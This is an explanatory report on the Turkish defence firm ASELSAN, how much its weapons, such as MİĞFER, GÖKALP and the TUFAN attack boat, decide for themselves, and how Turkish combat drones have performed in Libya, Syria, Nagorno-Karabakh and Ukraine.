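# ASELSAN and AI-enabled autonomous weapons in Türkiye's defence industry

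## What is ASELSAN, and why did Türkiye build its own arms industry?

ASELSAN is a defence electronics company headquartered in Ankara. Its name is short for the Turkish for "military electronic industries". It makes military radios, radars, cameras, jammers, gun mounts and air defence systems, mainly for the Turkish Armed Forces and increasingly for export. It also has a smaller civilian business, with products ranging from metro signalling to a heart-lung machine.

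ASELSAN is a recent arrival in the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and Türkiye usually comes up because of its drones, which other Turkish firms build. ASELSAN's role was to supply sensors and electronics, but in 2026 it began to show its own attack craft. Defense News (2026) reported that the company presented two systems at the Saha Expo arms fair in Istanbul: Tufan, an uncrewed boat that destroys itself in the attack, and Kılıç, a family of uncrewed underwater vehicles with warheads. The Kılıç vehicles can work in swarms and run either autonomously or over a satellite link. Chief executive Ahmet Akyol said that everything he had described "could realistically be in inventory by 2027", though this is the manufacturer's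 own forecast.

### A company born of an embargo

In July 1974 Türkiye sent troops to Cyprus after a coup backed by the military government in Athens. The US Congress responded with an arms embargo that lasted from February 1975 until 1978. The embargo hurt Turkish forces because they relied on American equipment and spare parts. The Turkish Land Forces Foundation set up ASELSAN at the end of 1975, and production began at Macunköy, in Ankara, in early 1979, according to ASELSAN's *Condensed Consolidated Interim Financial Statements and Independent Auditor's Limited Review Report* (2026). The embargo had ended by then, so the company served as protection against a future one.

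ASELSAN's majority owner is now the Turkish Armed Forces Foundation (TSKGV), which a 1987 law created to make or import weapons and equipment for the armed forces. The foundation holds 74.20 percent of the capital and controls the company. The other 25.80 percent trades on the Istanbul stock exchange, where ASELSAN has been listed since 1990. In mid-2026, ASELSAN owed the foundation about TL 1.45 billion of the TL 1.95 billion dividend for 2025.

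The state is also the main customer. The Presidency of Defence Industries (SSB), the agency that buys arms and directs the industry, accounted for TL 26.9 billion of ASELSAN's sales in the first half of 2026, or 30 percent of revenue, down from 37 percent a year earlier. Sales to all related parties, which include SSB, TSKGV's other companies and joint-venture partners, made up 57 percent of revenue. SSB also pays for much of the work in advance. At the end of June, ASELSAN held about TL 34 billion in SSB advances for goods and services it had yet to deliver.

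The state's third role is as regulator. The Ministry of National Defence licenses arms production and exports, so ASELSAN needs the government's permission to export the products that the government paid it to develop.

People also move between these bodies. Haluk Görgün, an electrical engineer, ran ASELSAN until June 2023, when President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appointed him head of SSB. Akyol took over as chief executive that year. Görgün now decides what Türkiye buys from the company he used to run. This speeds up coordination, but it also makes it hard to find an independent check on the company's claims inside the Turkish procurement system.

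### How big is ASELSAN?

The 2024 figures still in circulation, $3.48 billion in revenue and about 12,000 staff, are well out of date. The table compares the 2025 results, which Hürriyet Daily News and Breaking Defense (2026) reported, with those for the first nine months of 2026. The nine-month figures come from Hürriyet Daily News' *Aselsan's order backlog tops $30 billion* (2026), except for the exact backlog, which comes from Haberler's *ASELSAN'ın hasılatı ilk 9 ayda reel yüzde 28 artarak 151,5 milyar TL'ye* (2026). All these figures originate in the company's own disclosures.

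| | Full year 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | TL 180.5 billion | TL 151.5 billion |
| New contracts | $9.6 billion | $14 billion |
| of which exports | over $2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Order backlog at end of period | $20.4 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Research and development | $1.36 billion | $1.3 billion |

Lira figures from different reports cannot be compared directly, because Turkish accounting rules require companies to restate past results in current purchasing power, and prices roughly tripled in the three years to June 2026. Daily Sabah reported revenue of nearly TL 90.9 billion for the first nine months of 2025. The 2026 figure is two thirds higher than that, but revenue grew 28 percent in real terms.

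The backlog, or contracted work not yet delivered, has grown faster than anything else. In August 2026 ASELSAN (2026) reported a backlog of $23.2 billion, and Akyol expected it to reach $30 billion "from next year onward". The company passed that mark by the end of September, after signing about $9 billion of contracts in three months. New orders were running at 4.4 times sales, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ASELSAN'ın 9 aylık cirosu 151,5 milyar lira oldu*. A ratio that high reflects a growing queue of undelivered work as much as it reflects demand, and Akyol named timely delivery as the priority. Investment in capacity and technology more than tripled to $684 million, and the first phase of a large new plant at Oğulbey, outside Ankara, has opened. However, Richardson (2026), in *Aselsan cites IAMD sales as contributing to 45% order backlog increase*, noted that operating profit fell by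 2 percent in the first half while revenue rose by 25 percent.

ASELSAN put its research and development spending in the first half at $804 million, about 45 percent of revenue at Richardson's exchange rate. Its income statement for the same period shows research and development expenses of only TL 3.05 billion, or some $60 million. The larger figure probably includes development that customers pay for through their contracts and development that the company books as an asset. If so, it covers real engineering work but does not measure how much money ASELSAN risks on its own ideas. The company names satellites, quantum computing, underwater systems, propulsion, microelectronics, lasers and long-range guided munitions as its priorities. It does not list artificial intelligence, although it attributes a share of its sales to "AI-powered urban security".

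Staff averaged 17,024 across the group in the first half of 2026, against 14,143 for 2025.

Export figures also depend on what is counted. Daily Sabah reported that new export contracts rose from $267 million in 2021 to a little over $1 billion in 2024, and the 2025 total was double that. Deliveries lag behind contracts and reached $958 million in 2025, including "indirect" exports, presumably ASELSAN equipment inside other Turkish firms' products. Exports have grown from 11 percent of revenue in 2024 to 25 percent, and the company wants 40 percent by 2030. TRT Haber's *ASELSAN'dan bu yıl üçüncü büyük ihracat rekoru* reported that ASELSAN has since signed a $1.1 billion air defence contract, the largest single export in its history, after two other record deals announced in October 2026.

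Most of ASELSAN's wholly owned foreign subsidiaries are sales offices. They operate in Azerbaijan, Ukraine, Hungary, Chile, Malaysia, the Philippines, Oman and the United Arab Emirates. Joint ventures in the Emirates, Qatar, Kazakhstan and Jordan do more than sell, and the Qatari one covers remote-controlled weapon systems. In Türkiye, ASELSAN owns half of a chip maker that produces semiconductors for its radars, in partnership with Bilkent University in Ankara. It also owns all of BITES, a software firm that works on artificial intelligence and simulation. Employees can take master's degrees and doctorates at partner universities while working, through an in-house academy.

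### Why self-reliance became policy

The 1975 embargo started the policy, but an independent industry took a long time to develop. Parliament created SSB's forerunner in 1985, and the industry's early growth came largely from working with foreign firms. The best-known case is the F-16 fighter, which Türkiye assembled under an American licence from the 1980s. Turkish engineers learned a great deal this way, but the country still could not use or modify much of its equipment without foreign permission.

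Drones made that dependence hard to bear. The army wanted constant surveillance of the mountains in the south-east, where it was fighting the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). In 2005 Türkiye ordered ten unarmed Heron drones from Israel. They arrived years late, in 2010, partly because a Turkish camera made by ASELSAN was heavier than the original and difficult to fit. In May 2010 Israeli commandos killed Turkish activists aboard the Mavi Marmara, a ship bound for Gaza, and relations between the two countries collapsed. Turkish officials later complained that Herons sent to Israel for repair were slow to come back. Ankara took the episode as proof that a supplier can withhold support when it is needed most. The delay over the camera was also an early sign that replacing one foreign part with a domestic one can set back the whole system.

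Armed drones were even harder to get. Türkiye asked the United States for Predators and Reapers, but opposition in Congress blocked a sale. Turkish firms then built their own drones, but these still relied on imported parts, which became clear when Canada stopped exporting their targeting cameras.

The most recent pressure came from the United States, after Türkiye bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system. The first deliveries arrived in July 2019, and the United States removed Türkiye from the F-35 fighter programme the same month. In December 2020, the United States imposed sanctions on SSB under the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA), a 2017 law that penalises large purchases from Russia's arms industry. The sanctions bar US export licences for goods and technology going to SSB, restrict its access to credit, and freeze the US assets of several officials.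 They do not target ASELSAN, but SSB is its largest customer, so the licence ban can still block American parts for SSB projects.

President Donald Trump promised to end the sanctions in July 2026, around the time of the NATO summit in Ankara (Pamuk and Hayatsever, 2026, *US will lift sanctions on Turkey, possibly sell F-35 fighter jets*). Two days later, Turkish defence officials asked for more, calling for an end to "all overt or covert restrictions on our defense industry" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye expects US to lift all sanctions, defense officials say*). The sanctions were still in force on 2 October. Trump told reporters that he saw no obstacle to lifting them but gave no timetable (Hürriyet Daily News, *Trump sees no obstacle to lifting Türkiye sanctions*).

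### What the policy has produced

Turkish officials put defence and aerospace exports at $248 million in 2002, $7.15 billion in 2024 and just over $10 billion in 2025. The country's exporters' assembly compiles these totals from customs records, so they cover goods that left the country in a given year and exclude contracts still awaiting delivery. They also include civil aircraft parts and hunting guns. Drones account for much of the recent rise.

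The other official number is domestic content, which the government says has risen from about 20 percent in 2002 to more than 80 percent. This is much harder to check because the result depends on whether one counts the full value of contracts that go to Turkish companies or subtracts the engines, chips and materials that those companies import. The difference can be large. The percentage also doesn't show how critical the imported parts are. Türkiye's new fighter, the Kaan, is a national project but uses American engines, and in September 2025 Foreign Minister Hakan Fidan said publicly that the licences for them were stuck in Congress.

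Besides ASELSAN, five firms matter most here:

- Baykar, a private family company, builds the Bayraktar TB2 and larger armed drones.
- TUSAŞ (Turkish Aerospace Industries) makes aircraft, including the Anka drones and the Kaan.
- STM is an engineering company that designs warships and makes the Kargu, a small loitering munition, meaning an armed drone that circles and then dives onto its target.
- Roketsan produces missiles and rockets, among them the small guided bombs that Turkish drones carry.
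- Havelsan writes command-and-control software and builds simulators.

These firms are one another's customers as well as competitors. In the first half of 2026, TUSAŞ bought TL 10.9 billion of goods and services from ASELSAN, and Roketsan bought TL 3.8 billion. ASELSAN, Roketsan and Havelsan also share the contracts for Steel Dome, the project to join Türkiye's air defences in one network. A finished weapon may therefore combine one firm's airframe with another's camera and a third's warhead. Its degree of autonomy depends on software that may come from any of them.

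### Four things that "autonomous" can mean

Turkish manufacturers, like their competitors elsewhere, use the word "autonomous" loosely. Four functions are worth keeping apart.

A person controls a remotely piloted drone over a data link and releases its weapons. The drone may take off, hold its course and land by itself, but it is still remotely piloted because a human operator decides whether to fire and at what.

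Automatic target tracking keeps a camera or gun pointed at an object. The operator still chooses the target, usually by marking a vehicle on a screen. The software then finds the same shape in each new image, predicts where it will move and turns the mount to follow. People do this badly by hand, so automating it makes a hit more likely.

Autonomous navigation lets a craft find its own way. It can follow waypoints using satellite positioning or, where jamming blocks the signal, compare camera images with a stored map. A boat that crosses a strait without a helmsman is navigating autonomously even if it is unarmed.

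An autonomous weapon system is one that selects and attacks targets without waiting for a person to approve each strike. Its software sorts the objects its sensors detect and attacks those that match a target profile. Some weapons, such as ships' guns that fire on incoming missiles, have done this for decades within narrow limits. The dispute is mostly about wider uses, especially against people.

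A single weapon can have all four functions, and a software setting may determine which are active at a given time. For example, describing the Kılıç underwater vehicle as autonomous may mean only that it steers itself, which it must do because radio hardly travels through water, or it may mean that it also chooses which ship to attack.

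## What do ASELSAN's AI-enabled weapons decide for themselves?

The ASELSAN weapons that have been in service longest automate tracking and aiming, but a gunner decides when to shoot. At least one of the counter-drone weapons ASELSAN showed in 2026 can also fire without waiting for a person. ASELSAN advertises its new attack boat and underwater vehicles as autonomous but does not state who approves an attack. Most of this information comes from the manufacturer or from trade journalists it briefed. It describes what the systems are meant to do and includes little about how often they make mistakes.

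### From cameras to complete weapons

ASELSAN's best-known contribution to armed drones is the camera. Baykar's TB2 originally carried the MX-15D, a turret made by the Canadian firm L3Harris Wescam, with day and thermal cameras and a laser that marks targets for guided bombs. Canada suspended new arms export permits for Türkiye in October 2019, after a Turkish offensive in northern Syria, but later made an exception for these sensors. In October 2020 it suspended the sensor permits too, after reports that Azerbaijan was using the cameras on TB2s in Nagorno-Karabakh. Foreign Minister Marc Garneau cancelled 29 permits in April 2021 after concluding that Türkiye had broken its assurances about how the equipment would be used.

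ASELSAN was already developing a replacement, the Common Aperture Targeting System (CATS), and a TB2 used it to fire a guided munition in November 2020. Trade reports described the early CATS turrets as heavier than the MX-15D, and extra weight reduces a small aircraft's endurance or payload. Image quality is harder to compare because the manufacturers have not published results from a common test. Canada dropped the blanket restrictions in January 2024, just after Türkiye ratified Sweden's entry into NATO, and resumed judging permits case by case. By then Baykar had a domestic supplier, and ASELSAN had a successor to CATS, the ASELFLIR 500.

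Much of ASELSAN's AI work concerns components such as these cameras. The company applies AI to electronic warfare, sonar, air defence, uncrewed surface vessels, electro-optics and guidance, according to Polygon Journal's *AI boosts efficiency at ASELSAN* (2025). The aselsaneXt programme, which began in 2024, placed AI specialists in seven parts of the business. ASELSAN credits AI with saving 650,000 working hours and about $35 million in a year. Those figures measure productivity inside the company, not how well a weapon recognises its target.

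Sırt (2025) reported in *Türkiye harnesses AI to power defense industry* that ASELSAN's research centre works on computer vision, language processing and decision-making. Universities do some of the research, including Hacettepe University in Ankara, which has a joint AI laboratory with ASELSAN. Istanbul Technical University built ASELSAN a counter-drone aircraft that follows its target by camera and navigates without GPS. ITU ARC's *GPS Independent Anti-UAV Drone Project Delivered to ASELSAN* presented the aircraft as a defence for sites such as airports, where jamming may not be an option.

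At the UMEX fair in Abu Dhabi in January 2026, ASELSAN still presented itself as a supplier for other firms' uncrewed vehicles, stressing sensors, payloads and control systems over finished platforms, according to Army Recognition's *ASELSAN Reveals Subsystem-Focused Strategy for Military Autonomous Systems at UMEX 2026* (2026). Four months later, at the Saha Expo in Istanbul, it launched complete weapons of its own. Army Recognition's *ASELSAN Reveals New Multi-Domain Warfare Architecture and Autonomous Combat Systems* (2026) described the company as now joining sensors, weapons and command systems together.

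The change was less abrupt than it appears from the two fairs. ASELSAN had already developed the MARLIN, a 15-metre uncrewed vessel, with Sefine Shipyard, and Akyol told Defense News that the new Tufan attack boat builds on it. But the company's responsibility has changed, because a firm that sells the whole weapon also designs the connection between the camera and the warhead. When a firm sells only the camera, it leaves the decision to fire to whoever builds and operates the drone.

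### The steps of an engagement

"Autonomous" is easier to pin down if an attack is divided into six steps:

1. **Search.** A radar or camera scans an area.
2. **Detect.** Software or a person notices an object against the background.
3. **Track.** Software links successive detections and predicts where the object will go.
4. **Classify.** Software or a person judges what the object is, for example a bird or a drone, and whether it is friendly.
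5. **Decide to fire.** Software or a person picks a target and a weapon, and then releases the weapon.
6. **Guide.** The system aims the gun, or steers the munition, until it hits.

AI is most useful in the second, third and fourth steps. Engineers train a program on many labelled images or radar returns, and the program gives each new object a label and a confidence score. The designers choose how high the score must be before the system treats something as a threat. A lower threshold catches more real attackers but raises more false alarms. A person who approves a strike based on the label relies on that threshold, usually without seeing it.

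**SARP** is a remote weapon station, a machine gun or grenade launcher on a motorised mount that a gunner operates from under armour or from a distance. ASELSAN's *SARP Stabilized Advanced Remote Weapon Platform* (2017) lists target tracking and ballistic calculation among the weapon's automatic functions. The gunner searches with the cameras and picks a target, and the software keeps the gun on it. Valpolini's *Aselsan SARP Next Gen dual RCWS will be available in late 2024* (2023) explains that a newer version can turn towards the source of incoming gunfire, but only if the operator selects that mode.

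ASELSAN had sold more than 4,000 weapon stations by 2023, and the Turkish armed forces use about 2,500 of its SARP stations, according to Shephard's *Aselsan adds new capability to SARP*. ASELSAN now plans to give SARP AI-powered targeting against drones. TurDef's *ASELSAN's SARP RCWS Gains C-UAS Capability* called this a cheap and quick way to spread drone defences through the army. Because so many SARPs are already in service, the upgrade would also spread automated targeting faster than a new weapon could.

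**KORKUT** is an armoured vehicle with two 35 mm guns that can hit aircraft, drones and cruise missiles up to 4 km away. A separate command vehicle with a search radar normally directs up to three gun vehicles. Its software ranks threats, assigns them to guns and sends a "friend or foe" query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Army Technology's *KORKUT Self-Propelled Air Defence Gun System* lists a crew of driver, gunner and commander.

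TurDef's *Aselsan offers 35-mm anti-aircraft gun Korkut to Ukraine* reported that KORKUT can work "completely autonomously" or under a higher-level system. Here the phrase probably means without orders from a higher headquarters, rather than without a crew. The word is similarly ambiguous when applied to ASELSAN's GÖKDENİZ naval gun. ADJ's *ASELSAN’s KORKUT 100/25 SB, GOKDENİZ For Short-Range Air Defence* credited one version with "full autonomous operation" because it does not need the ship's combat management system.

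The Turkish army ordered 40 KORKUT systems and 13 command vehicles in 2016. KORKUT has since protected troops on cross-border operations, according to SavunmaTR's *Korkut Hava Savunma Sistemi Nedir*. A lighter 25 mm version for use against small drones adds AI algorithms. Janes (2025) reported that this version will join Steel Dome.

**GÖKALP** destroys drones with other drones. A radar finds the target, and a launcher on a pickup or trailer sends up an interceptor. *Aselsan add new elements to its Steel Dome widening its C-UAS capabilities* (Valpolini, 2026) describes two types. The E1 weighs 2 kg and rams targets up to 1 km away. The E2 weighs twice as much, reaches 7 km and carries a warhead. *GÖKALP Interceptor UAV-Based C-UAS System* (Azman, 2026) infers that the launcher can take several types of interceptor, because ASELSAN showed another Turkish company's interceptor beside its own.

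AI handles detection, classification and "engagement" for ASELSAN's GÖKALP interceptor, and a data link guides it during the middle part of its flight (Unmanned Systems Technology, *GÖKALP*). ASELSAN advertises "fully automatic interception" (Chomsky, 2026, *Aselsan launches advanced electronic warfare and counter-drone systems*), which could mean that no person approves the launch, or only that no pilot steers the interceptor afterwards. A comparable system in Ukraine automates 95 percent of the interception, but an operator still selects the target and orders the attack (Chomsky, *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs*). ASELSAN has not said whether GÖKALP also leaves these decisions to an operator.

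**TUFAN** is an 8.1-metre boat with an explosive warhead. *ASELSAN at SAHA 2026* (Naval News, 2026), which is sponsored company material, describes the boat as steering itself, avoiding obstacles and detecting targets with cameras. A swarm can split into groups, with some scouting while others strike. The listed targets include vessels and coastal infrastructure. ASELSAN does not state whether a person must confirm a target before the boat attacks, or whether an operator can call off an attack under way.

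| Step | SARP | KORKUT | GÖKALP | TUFAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Gunner, using cameras | Machine | Machine | Machine, using cameras |
| Detect | Gunner; newer version also senses gunfire | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Track | Machine | Machine | Machine | Not stated |
| Classify | Gunner; AI planned for drones | Machine queries friend or foe; crew's role not stated | Machine | Not stated |
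| Decide to fire | Gunner | Machine assigns targets to guns; crew aboard, but approval procedure not stated | Not stated; "fully automatic interception" advertised | Not stated |
| Guide | Machine calculates aim | Machine calculates aim | Machine, with data link in mid-flight | Machine navigates; control of final approach not stated |
| Status in 2026 | In service | In service | Shown in May | Shown in May |

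The **KILIÇ** underwater vehicles, also shown in May, can operate fully autonomously and use AI to help detect targets. According to *Aselsan unveils one-way attack AUVs and USV* (Yaylali, 2026), the small KILIÇ 10 has a range of 10 nautical miles and the larger KILIÇ 200 has a range of 100, or 200 with an extra battery. An operator can control the KILIÇ 10 through a fibre-optic cable. The KILIÇ 200 has satellite, radio and acoustic links, but the satellite and radio links need an antenna above the surface, and sound carries too little data for good live video. When the KILIÇ 200 is underwater and far from its operators, they probably cannot check what it is about to hit. The intended targets include ports and offshore energy facilities, where civilians may be working.

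### Weapons against small drones

ASELSAN sells several counter-drone weapons as one package, DRONDEF. İHTAR, the basic system, combines a radar and cameras with a jammer that cuts a drone's radio and satellite navigation signals. Jamming does not stop drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, so the package also includes weapons that do physical damage.

EJDERHA burns out drones' circuits with a microwave beam at up to 1 km and can hit several drones at once. ASELSAN calls the latest version "fully autonomous" because it now has its own radar. GÖKBERK is a laser that must stay on one spot long enough to burn through. The new 10-kilowatt version works between 150 metres and 2 km, with a tracking error of under 10 microradians, or less than 2 cm at 2 km. ASDNews' *GOKBERK Successfully Eliminates FPV Drone Threats* (2025) reported that ASELSAN tested an earlier GÖKBERK against first-person-view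 (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies through an onboard camera.

In June 2026 ASELSAN demonstrated the combination near Ankara to delegations from 20 countries. İHTAR detected five drones in three groups. ASELSAN says EJDERHA disabled the first two, İHTAR jammed the next two, and GÖKBERK burned the last. The command centre assessed the threats and assigned weapons automatically, but Prus's *ASELSAN demonstrates layered Drone Defence System against mini and micro UAV threats* does not report who authorised fire. The demonstration was also a mild test, because ASELSAN wrote the scenario and it involved only five drones. Company representatives told Valpolini that attackers in Ukraine send 100 fibre-optic drones at a time.

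**MİĞFER** is the clearest case of a weapon that can fire by itself. It is a turret with two automatic shotguns that protects a vehicle against drones at about 100 metres. AI classifies and ranks the targets. Valpolini wrote that the engagement "can be fully automated", and that crews often select this mode because a person may react too slowly. In this mode MİĞFER is an autonomous weapon system, although its targets are drones and its range is very short.

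### How Steel Dome connects them

The government approved Steel Dome (Çelik Kubbe), the project to network Türkiye's air defences, in August 2024. Anadolu Ajansı's *Türkiye'nin Gökyüzündeki Savunma Kalkanı "Çelik Kubbe"* named Roketsan, the state research institute TÜBİTAK SAGE and the munitions maker MKE as contributors alongside ASELSAN. DRONDEF is Steel Dome's lowest layer, and the long-range Siper missile is near the top.

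The links run through HAKİM, ASELSAN's command-and-control software. It uses AI to merge radar data, communications and intelligence into a single air picture, according to *Turkey sees nascent ‘Steel Dome’ as deterrent, export money maker* (Yaylali, 2025). Merging is difficult because two radars may report the same aircraft at slightly different positions, and the software has to determine whether there are one or two objects before it can recommend a weapon. A shared picture lets a gun fire at something that only a distant radar can detect, but it also means that one wrong label can reach every weapon in the network.

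Akyol has given two accounts of how a response is chosen. In Shephard's sponsored interview *No single technology is enough*, he said that the system can evaluate threats and assign a response automatically, but the same interview describes operators selecting the response. Both could be true if the software proposes a response and a person approves it, or if the rules differ by layer. It would make sense to keep a person in charge of long-range missiles, which can bring down an airliner, while short-range guns run automatically. But Türkiye has not published the rules for who may authorise fire at each layer.

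The government is buying the network in stages. The armed forces received almost 50 components, worth more than $460 million, in August 2025, and ASELSAN planned to deliver over 150 more in 2026. Three large contracts cover later years:

- **September 2025:** €1.65 billion, with deliveries from 2027 to 2031.
- **June 2026:** €780 million, with deliveries from 2028 to 2032. Helou (2026), in *Aselsan lands $900M deal to help Turkey build Steel Dome air defense*, noted that ASELSAN did not make clear what it would supply.
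- **July 2026:** about €1.47 billion, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Aselsan lands nearly $1.7B deal to expand Türkiye's air defense* (2026).

Together they come to €3.9 billion. Much of Steel Dome is therefore still on order, and it has not been tested in war as a complete network.

### Is machine speed necessary?

Akyol argues that systems that wait for a human decision struggle to react in time. This is plainly right for MİĞFER, because a drone at 100 km/h crosses the last 100 metres in under four seconds, and a gunner would need most of that time to notice and identify it.

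The argument is weaker for GÖKALP, whose main targets are slow, long-endurance attack drones. Its mobile radar can detect small drones at 40 km. At 180 km/h, a typical speed for this class, a drone takes about 13 minutes to cover that distance, which is ample time for a person to approve an interception. But if 100 drones arrive together, an operator has about eight seconds for each decision and can do little more than accept the software's recommendations, so human approval adds almost no protection.

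A weapon with a trained crew can still misidentify its target. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. The software had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radar missile, the jet did not respond to the friend-or-foe query, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Another Patriot battery killed a US Navy pilot ten days later. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that the batteries ran largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

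Small drones are even harder to identify, because most carry no friend-or-foe equipment and both sides in a war may fly the same commercial models. The harm from a mistake depends on the weapon. If MİĞFER shoots down a friendly quadcopter, the army loses a cheap aircraft, but the turret can point 20 degrees below horizontal, so its fire could endanger soldiers nearby. Strict limits on where and when the automatic mode runs, and on what it may shoot at, can keep that risk small.

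TUFAN and KILIÇ attack targets that may have people aboard, and the argument that a person would decide too slowly hardly applies to them. The attacker chooses when to strike, and a boat usually takes minutes to approach a ship. The practical reason for autonomy at sea is that jamming, distance or water may cut the link to the operator. A navy can deal with this by having a person choose the target before launch and programming the weapon to abort if it cannot find that target. ASELSAN has not said whether its naval weapons work this way.

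## How autonomous are Türkiye's combat drones, and what have they done in war?

Türkiye's best-known combat drones can take off, navigate and land by themselves, but people choose their targets and release their weapons. The newer aircraft automate more of the flying, including formation flight between jets. Much less is public about what their software does during an attack.

### What the TB2 does by itself

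The Bayraktar TB2 is a propeller-driven aircraft with a 12-metre wingspan. Its automatic flight functions include taxiing, take-off, route-following and landing, according to Baykar's *Bayraktar TB2*, and it can navigate without GPS by combining readings from its own sensors. Three people, including a pilot and a payload operator, work in a truck-mounted ground station up to about 300 km away (The Guardian's *Bayraktar TB2 drone* (2022)).

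In a typical strike, the payload operator uses the camera turret to find and choose a target, and tracking software keeps the camera on it. The operator points a laser at the target and releases a MAM, one of Roketsan's small guided bombs. A sensor in the bomb's nose detects the reflected laser light, and the bomb steers towards it. Because the laser has to stay on the target until impact, the crew can make the bomb miss in the last seconds by moving the beam away.

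The TB2 is a remotely piloted drone with autonomous navigation and automatic target tracking. Its crew needs a working radio link to attack, so an enemy with good jammers can stop an attack.

### Who counted the kills and losses?

Most published figures come from Oryx, a Dutch open-source group that catalogues photographs and videos of wrecked equipment. *A Monument Of Victory* (2021), which Oryx has kept updating, lists 884 targets that TB2s destroyed in eight conflict zones. About two thirds of them date from the 44-day war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, for which Mitzer and Oliemans (2021) count 567 ground targets. Oryx lists Ukraine's losses separately in *Attack On Europe* (Janovsky, naalsio26 and colleagues, 2022).

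There is no comparable loss count for Libya or Syria. In *International Security*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) pieced together figures from press reports, analysts' studies and a database of drone crashes.

| War | Destroyed by TB2s | Drones lost | Source of the loss figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2019–20 | No separate total | 22 of the Tripoli government's 24 | Calcara and colleagues |
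| Syria, March 2020 | No separate total | 10 Turkish drones in a few days | Calcara and colleagues |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | 567 ground targets | 2 TB2s | Oryx data, in Calcara and colleagues |
| Ukraine, since 2022 | More than 35 by October 2023 | 26 TB2s by July 2026 | Janovsky and colleagues |

Oryx counts only what someone has photographed or filmed, so its totals are minimums. They probably also overstate the TB2's successes relative to its losses, because the drone records its own strikes and armies like to publish the successful ones, whereas a lost TB2 is counted only if a picture of the wreck appears. In some cases Oryx had only footage from the ground and relied on witnesses who said a drone was responsible. It also left out strikes on people, so the figure of 884 does not show how many people the TB2 has killed.

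The Ukrainian figure shows how easily such numbers change in retelling. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just brought back its Bayraktar TB-2 drones* reported that Russia shot down 26 TB2s in 2022 and 2023, but the list records four of them as destroyed on the ground. TWZ's *Ukraine’s TB-2 Bayraktar Drones Are Striking Russian Forces Again* (2025) placed all 26 losses before the end of March 2022, which is almost certainly too early.

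### Did these drones transform warfare?

Oryx argues that the TB2, a fairly cheap drone, hunted down modern Russian-made air defences, such as the Buk-M2 and Pantsir-S1, with few losses. It also argues that without the TB2, Libya's internationally recognised government might have been wiped out, and Armenia would probably still control Nagorno-Karabakh.

Calcara and colleagues tested three claims behind the idea of a drone revolution: that drones evade air defences and so favour the attacker, that low prices help weak armies catch up with strong ones, and that precise long-range strikes make close combat unnecessary. They rejected all three after studying Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, the wars most often cited as proof of such a revolution.

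They argue that air warfare has been a contest between hiding and finding since at least the 1960s. An aircraft survives if its side can avoid, deceive, jam or destroy the enemy's radars. Air defences survive if their crews can find aircraft without giving away their own position. A drone is one part of this contest, so the same model can do very well or very badly depending on the other parts.

Between May and July 2019, Türkiye gave Libya's Tripoli government 12 TB2 drones. The opposing Libyan National Army, which had Pantsir air defences from the United Arab Emirates, destroyed almost all of them within months, some while they were parked. In November Türkiye sent two batteries of Hawk anti-aircraft missiles, the KORAL jammer and trained personnel, and the drone strikes resumed.

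Conditions in Nagorno-Karabakh favoured the TB2 from the start. Most of Armenia's air defences dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and many could not track small, slow aircraft. Azerbaijan converted old An-2 biplanes to remote control and flew them as bait. Armenian crews revealed their positions when they switched on their radars to track the biplanes, and Azerbaijan hit those positions with loitering munitions and anti-radar missiles. The TB2s could then operate almost freely. Azerbaijan also outspent Armenia on defence by more than three to one, so the drones helped the stronger side. Even then, soldiers had to take the decisive town of Shusha on foot. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched there for five days and fought in the streets, in fog that kept the drones away.

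Part of this dispute is about what counts as success. Calcara and colleagues treat heavy losses as failure, but losing 22 drones is very different from losing 22 jets with their pilots. TWZ makes this point about Ukraine, which can risk a TB2 where it would not risk a crew. The critics are more convincing when they reject the idea that drones let poor armies match richer ones. In all three wars, the side that used TB2s well had Turkish jammers and training, and often Turkish personnel, which a poor army cannot buy for the price of a few aircraft.

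The study covers medium-altitude drones such as the TB2, so it does not settle the argument over the small FPV drones that now dominate the front in Ukraine. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, examined the full range of drones in that war and also concluded that they had not changed its basic character. A later article, *The drone revolution?*, criticises the debate as polarised.

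#### KORAL in Syria

Apart from cameras, ASELSAN's main contribution to these campaigns is KORAL, a truck-mounted system that detects radar signals, locates their source and transmits signals of its own. KORAL's signals can hide the radar's echoes in noise or create false echoes that look like aircraft to the radar crew.

During the battle for Idlib in early 2020, Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers through their phones and used the KORAL jammer to blind and deceive Russian-made air defences. TB2s and TUSAŞ's Anka-S drones then attacked or passed coordinates to the artillery. Calcara and colleagues report that Türkiye abruptly lost its advantage when Syrian troops switched from phones to paper messages. In Libya in May 2020, air defence crews countered the jammer by turning off their radars and searching with cameras, and they shot down several Turkish drones.

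Both episodes fit the argument that jamming and skill decide the outcome, but they don't show how much KORAL achieved by itself. It arrived in Libya with missiles and trained crews. Idlib is minutes from the Turkish border by air, and Syrian crews were poor at hiding their equipment. No public measurements separate KORAL's effect from these other factors.

#### The TB2 in Ukraine

Ukraine offers a better test because the TB2 fought the same enemy there as conditions changed. In the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, TB2s hit Russian columns heading for Kyiv, and they later helped Ukraine retake Snake Island in the Black Sea. Russia then brought up layered air defences and jammers, which led Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist quoted in RUSI's *War in Ukraine*, to expect Ukraine to use the drones more sparingly in the east. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (Calcara, Gilli and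 colleagues, July 2022) warned that enthusiasm for this class of drone overlooked its vulnerability.

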